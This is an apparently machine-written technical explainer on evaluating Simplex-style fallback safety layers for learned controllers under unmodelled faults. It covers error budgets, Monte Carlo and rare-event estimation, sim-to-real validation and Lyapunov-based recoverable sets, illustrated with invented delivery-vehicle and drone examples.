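# Evaluating fallback safety layers for learned controllers under unmodelled faults

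## Learned controllers, backup controllers and the faults that matter

A learned controller, usually a neural network, gets its behaviour from training on data or in simulation, whereas a conventional controller follows equations that an engineer wrote. Learned controllers can fly drones, steer cars and balance robots, sometimes better than any conventional design, but engineers have no general way to prove that one will never do something dangerous. They therefore often let the learned controller run the machine most of the time and add a fallback layer. This layer consists of a monitor that checks the machine's state or the learned controller's commands, a switch rule, and a simpler backup controller that takes over when the monitor detects danger.

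The safety that a fallback layer adds depends on what happens during demands, the rare occasions when the machine needs it. Demands are too rare and too dangerous to study by waiting for them, so engineers forecast the outcome using simulation and a list of possible faults. The forecast does not account for unmodelled faults, which are missing from the list but can still cause a crash.

### Why a learned controller is hard to verify

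Verifying a controller means showing that it meets its requirements, which in some fields are severe. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) explain in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that designers in commercial aviation must deal with every failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours. That is roughly 114,000 years of continuous flight, far more than any test campaign can cover, so most of the evidence has to come from analysing how the controller works. This analysis is much harder for a large neural network than for a conventional control law, which consists of a few equations.

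Neural networks can be analysed within limits. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) cites tools that bound a network's outputs over a specified set of inputs, and work that verified trained controllers together with a model of the machine, including an emergency braking system. These results hold only for the specified inputs and model. Zheng and colleagues still regard complete verification as out of reach for realistic systems, where camera images pass through several learned stages before the machine moves.

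Learned controllers also have more practical problems. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) starts with distribution shift, in which a network in service meets inputs unlike its training data and its outputs may be worthless. An attacker can also cause a confident wrong answer by altering an input too slightly for a person to notice. In some cases, a printed patch placed in the scene is enough. The chips and software that run large networks are designed for good average speed, so outputs are occasionally late, and a steering command that would have been correct on time can be wrong by the time it reaches a moving vehicle.

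### The Simplex architecture

The standard response predates the current generation of learned controllers and began as a way to upgrade feedback control and radar systems safely while they were running. Factories had the same need. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant whose line manager refused a process improvement that had already worked in a pilot plant, because the last attempt to modify the control code had brought the whole process down. The usual protection at the time was to run copies of the software on several computers and use the majority output, but every copy contains the same design errors. Voting also makes upgrades difficult. If a minority of the computers get the new software, the rest outvote them, and if a majority get it, a bug in it can make the whole system fail.

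Their alternative, the Simplex architecture, keeps a trusted controller on standby while the new one runs, and evaluates the new one by how the plant behaves. The two controllers need not agree on each command. In a demonstration, audience members inserted bugs of their choice into software that was balancing an inverted pendulum, and Sha and colleagues report that control could get better but never worse than before. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) then applied the design to a vapour-deposition process used to make semiconductors.

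Sha later called the principle "using simplicity to control complexity", and *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains it with sorting. Suppose a programmer has a slow sorting program that is proved correct and a fast one that nobody can verify. The fast one can run first, because checking that a list is in order is quick. If the check fails or time runs out, the slow program sorts the list. Control is harder because often nobody can tell whether a command is correct, but it may be possible to tell whether the backup could still cope with the state the command leads to. Sha's rule is to reject any command that might lead to instability and give all others the benefit of the doubt. His practical example is the Boeing 777, whose modern flight control software should keep the aircraft within the range that a secondary controller, built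 on the much older control laws of the 747, can stabilise.

Hobbs and colleagues use the broader term "run-time assurance" for any mechanism that filters an unverified controller's output during operation and changes it when safety requires. The unverified controller may be a neural network or a human pilot. Simplex is the variety that switches entirely to a backup controller, while other varieties change the command as little as they can. In both cases, the safety argument does not depend on the main controller's internal workings, so a retrained network needs no new proof. Zheng and colleagues describe this as separating capability from authority, because the learned controller generates commands but they take effect only while certain conditions hold.

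Safety then depends entirely on the monitor, the switch, the backup controller and the model of the machine that all three rely on. Sha stated explicitly that their verification holds "under a given fault model".

### A delivery vehicle and its emergency brake

In a small driverless delivery vehicle, for example, a learned policy (here, a network that maps sensor readings to commands) uses camera images and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, to set steering and speed. The fallback is an emergency brake. Its monitor gets the distance to the nearest obstacle from the lidar and the speed from the wheels.

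The example is invented, but the arrangement is common. Nesti and colleagues built a rover with a camera, a lidar and a similar backup, and *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) proposes the same pairing for vehicles that follow a planned path. A brake is a convenient backup controller because a vehicle stopped in a safe place can stay there. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its backup manoeuvre has to end in something like a circle that it can fly safely for as long as necessary.

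Suppose the vehicle is doing 10 metres per second, a parked van stands 12 metres ahead, and the monitor makes its decision ten times a second. It assumes that the brake can slow the vehicle by 5 metres per second every second, which means a stop within 10 metres. The switch rule requires half a metre to spare. One control cycle, following the algorithm that Hobbs and colleagues set out, then goes like this:

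1. The learned policy proposes a command, in this case to hold the speed.
2. The monitor computes where that command would put the vehicle a tenth of a second later: 11 metres from the van, still at 10 metres per second.
3. From that predicted state, the monitor simulates full braking. The vehicle would stop with a metre to spare.
4. The margin is large enough, so the switch passes the command to the motors.

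In the next cycle the policy again outputs a command to hold the speed. The predicted state is now 10 metres from the van, and braking from there would take all 10 metres. The switch discards the command and applies the brake immediately, from 11 metres, so the vehicle stops a metre short of the van. Because the monitor always checks the predicted state one step ahead, the brake takes over in a state that passed the check a cycle earlier.

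The recoverable set is the set of all states from which, according to a given model, the backup controller can keep the vehicle safe from then on. An engineer can compute this set in advance for the monitor to consult, or the monitor can simulate the stop in each cycle, as it does here. The handover state is the state when the brake takes over.

Designs differ on what happens after the backup controller takes over. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) write in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the traditional Simplex design, the backup stays in charge permanently. Their own version retrains the neural network while the backup is in charge and returns control to the network once that is safe. Returning control too readily is risky. Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can make a machine unstable, even if each controller is sound on its own.

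### How engineers forecast the outcome

Every result in the worked example depended on the braking deceleration of 5 metres per second per second. Real brakes and sensors vary, so an analysis needs an error model, which lists the error sources included and gives a probability distribution for each. For the vehicle, the model might include errors in the lidar's distance reading and the speed reading, the delay before the brake takes effect, and the deceleration itself, distributed between 5 and 7 metres per second per second.

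An error budget is a table that divides the total allowed error among its sources. A budget for the half-metre margin might allot 20 centimetres to the distance reading, 20 to the brake's delay and 10 to the speed reading. Deceleration gets no share because the monitor already uses the lowest deceleration in the range.

A Monte Carlo capability estimate instead samples from the same error model. A computer draws a random value for each error source, simulates the stop, records whether the vehicle hit the van, and repeats this perhaps 100,000 times. If 30 runs end in a collision, the forecast is three failures in every 10,000 demands. More runs make that figure more precise, but they can't include conditions outside the error model. If the model puts deceleration between 5 and 7, for example, no run will simulate a stop at 4.

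### Five kinds of unmodelled fault

The simplest unmodelled fault is a known quantity outside its assumed range. Wet leaves on the road reduce the vehicle's deceleration to 4 metres per second squared. The vehicle starts braking 11 metres from the van but now needs 12.5 metres to stop, so it hits the van at about 3.5 metres per second. The monitor, switch and brake all worked as designed. Lowering the assumed deceleration to 4 would prevent this collision, but the vehicle would also brake two and a half metres earlier on every dry street.

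A change in the physics is more serious, because no values of the listed quantities describe the machine any longer. If the brake on one front wheel leaks, for example, the vehicle stops more slowly and swings to one side, but the monitor's model contains only motion in a straight line. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018) argue in *RSimplex* that physical damage can invalidate the safety limits that designers derived from Simplex's model of the machine. They add a second monitor, which estimates how far the machine's behaviour has drifted from the model and switches to a more robust backup when the drift passes a threshold. This works for a class of damage, such as a worn wheel that raises friction, provided the designers know in advance how large the change can be. The analysis assumes that no sensor or actuator fails, so it does not cover the leaking brake.

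A sensor fault that also misleads the monitor is worse in one way, because no system in the vehicle detects a problem. If a film of dirt covers the lidar window and the van disappears from the readings, the policy keeps its speed because the road appears clear, and the monitor does not intervene for the same reason. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables both the main system and its backup. Hobbs and colleagues recommend that designers check for missing signals and for values outside a reasonable range. Those checks will detect a dead lidar but not this fault, because an empty road is a reasonable reading.

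Errors can also occur in data, modes or interfaces, where every component works but the connection between them is wrong. Suppose a software update makes the wheel sensor report metres per second to a monitor that expects kilometres per hour. At 10 metres per second, the monitor reads the speed as 10 kilometres per hour and computes a stopping distance of about 80 centimetres instead of 10 metres. Zheng and colleagues warn of this pattern at the boundary between learned and conventional software, where a message can have the correct format and still make all later reasoning invalid. Modes are a related hazard, because a fallback layer usually has to stay inactive under some conditions. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which pulls an F-16 fighter up before it hits the ground, must not act during landing or aerial refuelling. If the delivery vehicle has a workshop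 mode that disables its emergency brake, someone will eventually send it out with that mode still on.

The last fault is an environment that nobody listed. Suppose a road crew has dug a trench across the street and the barrier has fallen over. The monitor measures the distance to things that stand on the road, so it misses the trench. Nesti and colleagues concede that for some machines it is difficult to write equations that include the unsafe situations at all. For their rover, they used a safety envelope, which limits quantities such as speed and the distance to nearby obstacles. That is sensible, but an envelope, too, can only restrict what its designers thought to measure.

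Which of these kinds a fault belongs to depends as much on the analysis as on the fault. For example, ice puts grip outside its range if a team's error model includes grip, but counts as an unlisted environment if the model leaves grip out.

### Three ways a fallback layer fails

A fallback layer may fail to act. In the cases of the dirty lidar, the trench and the forgotten workshop mode, the policy keeps driving and the brake is not applied. Hobbs and colleagues call this a missed detection when the monitor is at fault, but a broken switch has the same result.

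The fallback layer may also act and still fail to save the vehicle. On wet leaves, the brake comes on exactly when it should according to the monitor's model, but the vehicle still hits the van because the handover state was inside the recoverable set the engineers had calculated and outside the true one. With the mistaken speed units, the brake comes on many metres too late.

The fallback layer may also cause harm by acting when it should not. For example, the lidar may register steam from a manhole as a wall, making the vehicle brake hard in front of a cyclist. This is an unneeded takeover, because the learned policy would have driven through the steam without incident. Most unneeded takeovers only cause delay, but a safety rule that stops the vehicle on a level crossing puts it in danger.

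The developers of Auto GCAS took this last failure so seriously that they ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. Hobbs and colleagues admit that this order looks odd for a collision-avoidance system, but say it proved critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot in a study of the system thought that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off. In other machines, failing to intervene is worse than intervening needlessly. A lift door that reopens for no reason is a small nuisance, but one that closes on a person can injure them.

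A wider safety margin makes the brake act sooner, which reduces missed and late interventions but produces more unneeded ones. A Monte Carlo capability estimate can't show this trade-off if every simulated run begins when the brake comes on, because it then measures only how often braking works once it has started. The simulation has to include the monitor and its sensors to count missed interventions, and it also needs long stretches of ordinary driving in which nothing is wrong to count unneeded ones.

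## What an error budget or a Monte Carlo estimate can show

The delivery vehicle's error budget added shares of 20, 20 and 10 centimetres to get its half-metre margin. This is cautious, because the total reaches 50 centimetres only when all three errors are at their limits and push the same way. For independent errors, engineers usually take the root-sum-square instead (the square root of the sum of the squared shares), which here gives 30 centimetres. A smaller margin means fewer unneeded takeovers, but the right choice depends on how the errors behave together, which the list of shares doesn't show.

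### Root-sum-square budgets

Take a drone whose backup controller stops the motors and opens a parachute. The question is how far from its intended spot the drone lands, measured along the wind. In this invented budget, three errors contribute:

| Error source | Standard deviation | Sensitivity | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position reading | 3 m | 1 m per metre | 3 m |
| Parachute delay | 0.5 s | 8 m per second | 4 m |
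| Wind estimate | 2 m/s | 6 m per m/s | 12 m |

The standard deviation measures an error's typical size, and the sensitivity is how far the landing point moves for each unit of error. The drone flies at 8 metres per second, so each second of delay moves the landing point by 8 metres. It hangs under the canopy for six seconds, so each metre per second of unexpected wind moves the landing point by 6 metres.

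Write x₁, x₂ and x₃ for the errors in one particular landing and s₁, s₂ and s₃ for their sensitivities. If the errors are small, the landing point is off by

e = s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + s₃x₃

Squaring this gives squared terms such as s₁²x₁² and cross terms such as 2s₁s₂x₁x₂. If each error averages zero over many landings, each squared term averages to (s₁σ₁)², where σ₁ is the standard deviation of the error, so this is the square of a number in the table's last column. Each cross term averages to 2ρ₁₂(s₁σ₁)(s₂σ₂), where ρ₁₂ is the correlation between the two errors, a number from −1 to 1. Independent errors have zero correlation, so the cross terms vanish and the standard deviation of the landing error is

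σ = √(3² + 4² + 12²) = √169 = 13 metres

The largest entry, the wind error, accounts for most of the total. Halving it would reduce the total from 13 metres to about 8, whereas eliminating both the position error and the delay would only reduce it to 12. This comparison is the most useful part of a budget for a design team, because it shows where better hardware would help most.

The total error is larger when the individual errors tend to rise and fall together. Suppose gusty weather both delays the parachute and makes the drone underestimate the wind. If those two errors have a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the total rises from 13 metres to 14.7. If all three errors always rise and fall together, their contributions add up to 19 metres. Suppose the landing zone extends 39 metres each way, which is three standard deviations under the independent budget. If the total error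 follows the normal distribution (the bell curve), the drone misses the zone in about 0.3% of landings when the errors are independent and in 4% when all three rise and fall together.

Suppose the errors are independent, but the map places the landing zone 10 metres downwind of its true position. The budget omits this error because nobody knows about it. The landings still scatter by 13 metres, but around a point 10 metres off target, and the drone misses in about 1.3% of landings, nearly five times the forecast. The bias pushes every landing the same way, so it doesn't partly cancel out as random errors do.

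The sensitivities are also valid only near the conditions used to calculate them. If the learned controller hands over at 16 metres per second instead of 8, the same delay contributes 8 metres instead of 4. If it hands over too low for the canopy to open, no sensitivity describes the result.

### From a budget to a simulation

A Monte Carlo capability estimate needs no sensitivities, because the computer simulates every run in full. It can handle switches, skewed distributions and correlated errors. For the delivery vehicle, a complete estimate would go like this:

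1. Engineers add the correlations between error sources to the error model.
2. The computer draws a traffic scene and a value for each error.
3. It simulates the learned policy, monitor, switch, brake and vehicle together until the scene ends.
4. If a demand occurred, it records the handover state and whether the vehicle hit anything. A missed intervention counts as a demand too.
5. It repeats this with fresh draws until it has n demands, of which k ended in a collision. The estimated failure probability is p = k/n.
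6. Engineers attach a standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), which measures how far the estimate would typically move if they repeated the exercise with new random numbers.

The earlier forecast of three failures in 10,000 demands came from 100,000 simulated stops, so its standard error is about 0.5 in 10,000. The usual 95% interval, two standard errors each way, runs from about 2 to 4 in 10,000. Halving its width takes four times as many simulated stops.

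### What zero failures establish

The standard error formula breaks down when no run fails, because it gives zero, as though the failure rate were known exactly. A direct argument does better. If the true failure probability is p and the runs are independent, the chance that all n succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

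If the failure rate p were higher than the bound, the probability of no failures in n independent trials, (1 − p)ⁿ, would be less than 0.05. When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np), and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is close to 3/n.

| Runs without a failure | Exact 95% upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 40 | 7.2% | 7.5% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
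| 600 | 0.498% | 0.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.00999% | 0.01% |

In 1969, NASA simulated the Apollo 12 lunar module's ascent from the Moon 100 times without violating a mission constraint. On its own, that result bounds the chance of a violation at about 3%. Lowering the bound to commercial aviation's one-in-a-billion threshold would take three billion runs without a violation. The Apollo planners could not simulate a switch to the backup guidance system, so they would have excluded from their statistics any run that came close to one.

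The formula applies to both simulated and real runs, but the bound holds only for the conditions that produced the runs. Thirty thousand simulations without a failure therefore bound the failure rate only in the simulator.

### Sampling rare failures

If a brake fails in one demand in 10,000, an ordinary simulation produces, on average, one failure per 10,000 runs. Importance sampling draws the dangerous conditions more often than they really occur, then weights each run to correct for this. The weight is the probability of the run's conditions under the error model, divided by their probability under the proposal, which is the distribution the simulation actually drew from.

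Suppose the vehicle collides whenever the brake responds more than 0.3 seconds late, and the error model gives such a delay a probability of 1 in 10,000. A proposal that produces the delay in half of all runs gives each delayed run a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. Of 1,000 runs, about 500 end in a collision, and the estimate is 500 × 0.0002/1,000 = 0.0001, with a standard error of about 3%. Ordinary sampling would need ten million runs for the same precision.

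The example is simplified because it assumes that the engineer already knows what causes the collisions. With dozens of interacting variables, finding a good proposal distribution takes most of the effort. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) builds proposals from a mixture of simpler distributions. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) instead searches for failures inside a normalizing flow, a neural network that turns simple random numbers into samples from a complicated distribution. Both use a simulated aircraft ground-collision avoidance system as a test case.

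Other methods estimate the probability of a rare failure through a series of more common events. Suppose one stop in ten ends within 60 centimetres of the van, one in ten of those within 30, one in ten of those within 10, and one in ten of those in a collision. The probability of a collision is then one in 10,000, but each stage only requires estimating a probability of one in ten. At each stage, the computer generates new runs by varying the runs that got that far. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) describes a subset-type algorithm that also uses importance sampling. In numerical examples, it accurately estimated failure probabilities from one in 100 down to one in 100,000.

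These methods can fail without any visible sign. If the vehicle also collides when a steep slope coincides with a heavy load, a proposal built around late brakes may never draw that combination. The estimate is then too low, even though its standard error is small. *Enhanced Importance Sampling* identifies this poor coverage as a failure mode of the technique. The weights also need a known distribution to correct towards, and *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (2025) points out that the real-world distribution is not explicitly known. In practice the weights correct towards the error model's distribution, so rare-event sampling gives the same answer as a huge ordinary simulation of that model, in less time.

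### The term that more runs cannot reduce

Let q be the probability that an unmodelled fault is present at a demand. Let p_M be the probability that the fallback layer fails when no such fault is present, and p_U the probability that it fails when one is. Every demand belongs to one case or the other, so the true failure probability is

p = (1 − q)·p_M + q·p_U

A Monte Carlo estimate with a sound error model measures p_M. Suppose that p_M is 0.0001, that one demand in a hundred involves an unmodelled fault, and that the fallback layer then fails half the time:

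p = 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.000099 + 0.005 ≈ 0.0051

The true rate, p, is about fifty times the simulated rate, p_M. Ten million runs would narrow the 95% interval for p_M to between about 0.000094 and 0.000106, but p_M is the smaller term in p. Even if the team made the fallback layer perfect against every fault on its list, p would fall only from 0.0051 to 0.0050.

The values of q and p_U are made up, and real ones are hard to obtain for faults nobody has thought of. But p_U can't exceed 1, so p can't exceed p_M + q, and a team that could show q is below one in 10,000 would not need to know p_U. If p_U is 0.5, the unmodelled term stays below the modelled one only while q is below about one in 5,000.

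The value of q is easy to underestimate because it refers to demands rather than to ordinary operation. Suppose an unmodelled fault, such as a misaligned camera, is present for only 0.1% of driving time but makes demands ten times as frequent while it lasts. The fault is then present in about 1% of demands. Faults that confuse the learned controller are therefore more common at handover than an estimate based on the maintenance log would indicate.

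### Handover states and retraining

Even p_M depends on the learned controller as well as the brake, because it averages the failure probability over handover states, weighted by how often the controller hands over in each. The worked example in the previous section had a single handover state, and a simulation that always starts there measures only how well the brake works from that state. Spreading the starts evenly over the recoverable set doesn't give the right weights either, because a trained policy reaches some parts of the set often and others almost never.

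The handover states therefore have to come from the learned controller. Engineers can run it in simulation with the monitor active, save the state at each takeover, and start many runs from each saved state with newly sampled errors. They also need to compare the saved states with those logged at takeovers on real streets, because the network may drive differently on computer-generated images than on real ones.

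Retraining can change the states in which the backup controller takes over. Suppose the brake fails in 1 demand in 10,000 on a straight road and 1 in 100 on a bend. If 1% of the old policy's handovers happen on bends, the brake's average failure rate is about 2 in 10,000 demands. The retrained policy is better overall but takes corners faster, so 20% of its handovers happen on bends. The average failure rate rises about tenfold, to 21 in 10,000, even though the monitor, switch and brake are unchanged.

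The Simplex architecture is attractive partly because a retrained network needs no new proof. That advantage holds for a proof that covers every state in the recoverable set, at least while its model holds, but not for a failure probability averaged over the old policy's handover states. Statistical certificates for sets of starting states fall somewhere in between. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) estimates how often runs that start in a candidate set fail, with a finite-sample guarantee. This estimate can stay useful after retraining as long as handovers remain inside the set, but a set with a low overall failure rate can still contain a region where failures are common, and a new policy may hand over mostly from there.

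One way to deal with expiry is to test every new version before release, using data from the old one. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) does this with importance sampling over actions. The method logs runs of the policy already in service and weights each run's costs by how much more or less likely the new policy would have been to choose the same actions. The new policy goes into service only if an upper confidence bound on its expected cost is below a set limit. This requires the old policy to have some randomness, because the logs contain no data on actions it never takes.

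Each test has a small chance of approving an unsafe policy. If that chance stayed the same for every update, the chances would add up until the guarantee became meaningless. Tangri and Calliess instead fix a total allowance for this error over the system's lifetime and release half of it first, then a sixth, then a twelfth, in a series that adds up to the whole. In three benchmarks, which used one simulation to represent the real world and a deliberately optimistic one for training, their method stayed within its lifetime guarantee. A rival method that learned directly in the simulation representing the real world often deployed policies above the cost limit.

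Their guarantee concerns a policy's average cost, which suits frequent small violations better than a one-in-10,000 crash. It also assumes that the machine's dynamics and the distribution of starting states never change. A brake that wears out after the test breaks the first assumption, and engineers can't foresee this from logs that include no data from a worn brake.

### Using real trials to correct a simulation

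The simplest way to apply simulated results to a real machine is to assume that the simulator matches the machine. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, bound a robot's performance under the stated assumption that the simulator exactly represents the dynamics the robot will encounter. Any unmodelled fault that changes those dynamics violates this assumption.

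Engineers can instead measure the mismatch. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, sent robots to random positions, gave them random commands and compared their movements with the predictions of a very simple model. They took the largest discrepancy as the gap and used the zero-failure formula to bound how often a new discrepancy would be larger. With 95% confidence, the gap covered at least 99.5% of further discrepancies after 600 samples on the Robotarium, a shared laboratory of small robots at Georgia Tech, and at least 97% after 100 samples on a four-legged robot.

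They then added a random disturbance of up to this size at every simulation step and searched for controllers that met their safety requirement in at least 99% of simulated scenarios, again with 95% confidence. The chosen controllers succeeded in all 40 hardware runs on the Robotarium and all 10 on the four-legged robot. Those runs alone only bound the failure rates at 7% and 26%, so most of the claimed confidence depends on the simulation and the measured gap.

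The measured gap is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because the guarantee applies to one time step and the simulated tasks could last 200. If 0.5% of steps exceeded the gap independently, only about 37% of 200-step runs would stay within it throughout. Exceeding the gap need not cause a crash, but the robot is then outside the model used for verification. The simulated disturbance is also drawn independently at each step, so it tends to cancel out, whereas a dragging leg, like the misplaced map, causes an error in the same direction every time. The bound also holds only for the conditions sampled. An earlier study, *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022), distinguished between environments by their measured gaps, so a gap measured on one floor may not hold on another.

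Other methods correct the simulated average directly. Suppose the delivery vehicle fails in 2% of 10,000 simulated stops. The team repeats 100 of these stops, chosen at random, on a test track. The vehicle fails in six of them on the track, compared with three of the same 100 in simulation. The simulator therefore underestimated the failure rate by three percentage points on this sample, and adding those points to the original 2% gives a corrected estimate of 5%. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) turns this correction into a confidence interval that is valid for any number of trials.

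They tested it on a robot arm that picked up objects, mostly toy kitchen items, using 60 real trials, each with a simulated twin. For one policy, simulated and real scores correlated at 0.72, and adding up to 700 further simulations narrowed the interval from 0.187 to 0.16. Matching that with hardware alone would have taken over 25% more effort, by their measure of trials saved. In another experiment the correlation was about zero, and simulation saved nothing. In a check with up to 50,000 extra runs, more simulation stopped helping after a point, because the interval approached a minimum width set by the disagreement between the real trials and their twins.

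Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, give a formula that makes the dependence on correlation explicit. With n paired trials, k additional simulations and a correlation of ρ, the variance of their estimate is

(1/n) × (1 − ρ²·k/(k + n)) × the variance of a single real result

With unlimited simulation, a correlation of 0.9 between simulated and real results cuts the variance of the estimate to 19% of what real trials alone would give, while a correlation of 0.7 cuts it only to 51%. Badithela and colleagues caution that intervals built this way can miss the true value too often when there are few real trials, and their experiments suggested that extra simulations can make this worse. *X4Val* (2026) extends the approach to data without matched pairs, including results from earlier versions of a policy. Those results can therefore make the estimate for a new version more precise, provided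 that the new version has real trials of its own.

All of this works best for quantities that vary visibly from trial to trial, such as a robot arm's success rate. If the true failure rate is 0.0051, as in the example above, about 60% of test campaigns with 100 real stops will have no failures, and their paired results will give no sign that the simulator is too optimistic. Luo and colleagues state that their method addresses average performance and that validation must also measure extreme outcomes and target known failure modes. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) instead uses real tests for scenarios chosen to reveal failures. This is a better way to find failures, but the results are no longer a random sample from which to calculate a failure rate.

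*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) uses real trials to calculate an interval for the failure rate. For each possible rate, an imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets against that rate before every trial. If the rate is correct, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. The method rules out every rate against which the gambler reaches 20 dollars, and the remaining rates form the interval. Simulators only help to choose the bets, so a bad simulator makes the interval wider but never invalid. In tests that included a humanoid following commands and a four-legged robot struck by a pendulum, the intervals were on average about half as wide as those of comparable methods.

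The zero-failure bound also limits this method. If the gambler stakes everything on success against a failure rate of p, each success multiplies the money by 1/(1 − p), and it reaches 20 dollars when (1 − p)ⁿ falls to 0.05 after n successes. No allowed bet makes the money grow faster, so after 30 real trials without a failure, even a perfect simulator can't bring this method's upper bound below 9.5%.

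None of these methods can account for a fault that is absent from both the real trials and the simulator. The corrected averages and the betting intervals assume that the real trials are random draws from the conditions the machine will meet in service. Even if they are, 60 trials have a 55% chance of missing an unmodelled fault that is present in 1% of demands, and it takes 299 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Trials on a test track are seldom random draws from service conditions. For example, if the crew cleans the lidar and checks the brakes every morning, the fault rate q is close to zero on the track, whatever it is on the street.

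## Proofs that a fallback keeps the system safe, and what they assume

Random trials bound a failure rate only for the conditions they sample. A proof can show that the backup controller succeeds from every state in a given set, whatever the learned controller did beforehand, so engineers don't need to know how often each handover state occurs. But the proof is about a mathematical model, and it applies to the machine only as far as the machine behaves like the model.

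Each of these proofs relies on a recoverable set. Let d be the delivery vehicle's distance to an obstacle and v its speed. Braking at 5 metres per second squared takes v²/10 metres, so the recoverable set contains every state with d ≥ v²/10. This set is smaller than the set of states in which the vehicle has not yet crashed. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not crashed but can no longer avoid crashing. The set must also be forward invariant, meaning that the state never leaves it while the backup is in control. Full braking meets this condition because the stopping distance shrinks exactly as fast as the distance to the obstacle.

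School physics is enough to find the vehicle's recoverable set. An aircraft has many more interacting quantities, and finding its recoverable set is often the hardest part of the proof.

### The ellipsoid in classic Simplex

Classic Simplex computes the set in advance. Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues (2017) summarise the method in *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance*. Engineers approximate the machine by a linear model,

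ẋ = Ax + Bu

where x is a list of numbers that describes the state relative to its target, ẋ is its rate of change, u is the command, and A and B are fixed matrices. The backup controller's command is u = Kx, where K is a fixed matrix called the feedback gain. Under backup control, the machine therefore follows ẋ = (A + BK)x.

The engineers then look for a matrix P such that x′Px, a weighted sum of squares and products of the state's entries, is positive everywhere except at the target and always decreases while the backup is in control. This quantity is called a Lyapunov function and behaves like the energy of a pendulum with friction. The states with x′Px < 1 fill an ellipsoid. If the ellipsoid lies within the safety limits and the actuators can deliver the backup's commands everywhere inside it, it is a recoverable set, because x′Px starts below 1 and can only decrease. Standard optimisation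 software finds K and P together. According to Abdi and colleagues, engineers have used this method for Simplex designs as complicated as the automated landing of an F-16.

An example from Hobbs and colleagues has only two numbers in the state, a position x₁ and a speed x₂, which must both stay between −1 and 1. The backup commands an acceleration of −x₁ − x₂, and the Lyapunov function is

x′Px = 1.2x₁² + 0.2x₁x₂ + 1.1x₂²

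Under backup control, the Lyapunov function's rate of change is −0.2x₁² − 2x₂², which is negative everywhere except at the target. Inside the ellipsoid, the position never exceeds 0.92 and the speed never exceeds 0.96, so both limits hold.

If the machine is at position 0.9 and moving outward at 0.9, it will pass the limit about an eighth of a second later even under backup control. The ellipsoid correctly excludes this state, where x′Px is 2.0. If the machine is at the same position but moving inward at 0.9, the backup would bring it safely to the centre. The ellipsoid excludes this state too, because x′Px is 1.7, so a switch based on the ellipsoid would take over unnecessarily.

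The simplest rule switches to the fallback when x′Px gets close to 1, with a margin that depends on the time between checks. If the learned controller can command an acceleration of up to 2 in either direction, x′Px can rise by at most 5.3 per second inside the ellipsoid. A monitor that checks every 0.05 seconds can switch at 0.7, because x′Px can't reach 1 before the next check. If it checks every 0.1 seconds, the threshold has to drop to about 0.47.

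Abdi and colleagues also describe a less cautious rule, the one-step look-ahead that the delivery vehicle's monitor uses.

A falling x′Px guarantees that the machine stays safe but not that it recovers quickly. In *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, Adhikary and Dey (2026) add a recovery deadline by requiring x′Px to fall by at least a fixed fraction at every step. If that fraction is 10%, x′Px drops below a tenth of its initial value within 22 steps. They model noise with a normal distribution, which puts no limit on its size, so a rare, large disturbance could still push the state out of any bounded set.

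### Checking a backup plan at run time

There is no comparable direct procedure for nonlinear machines. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, by Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), replaces the advance proof with a check in every control cycle. The backup no longer needs a proof and can be a neural network itself. It proposes plans, which are lists of commands that should leave the machine permanently safe, and the monitor always keeps one approved plan in store. One cycle goes like this:

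1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The backup builds a plan that begins with that command.
3. The monitor predicts where the plan leads. If the machine stays safe throughout, and would remain safe if the last command were repeated forever, the new plan replaces the stored one. Otherwise the monitor keeps the old plan.
4. The monitor sends the first command of the stored plan to the actuators and removes it from the plan, unless it is the only one left.
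5. The machine moves, and the next cycle begins.

The safety proof is a short induction. Suppose the stored plan is safe from the current state. After the machine carries out the first command, the rest of the plan is safe from the new state, and the monitor replaces it only with another safe plan. So if the first stored plan is safe, every later one is too, whatever the two controllers propose. The proof also holds when computation is slow, because the monitor can abandon an unfinished check and follow the stored plan.

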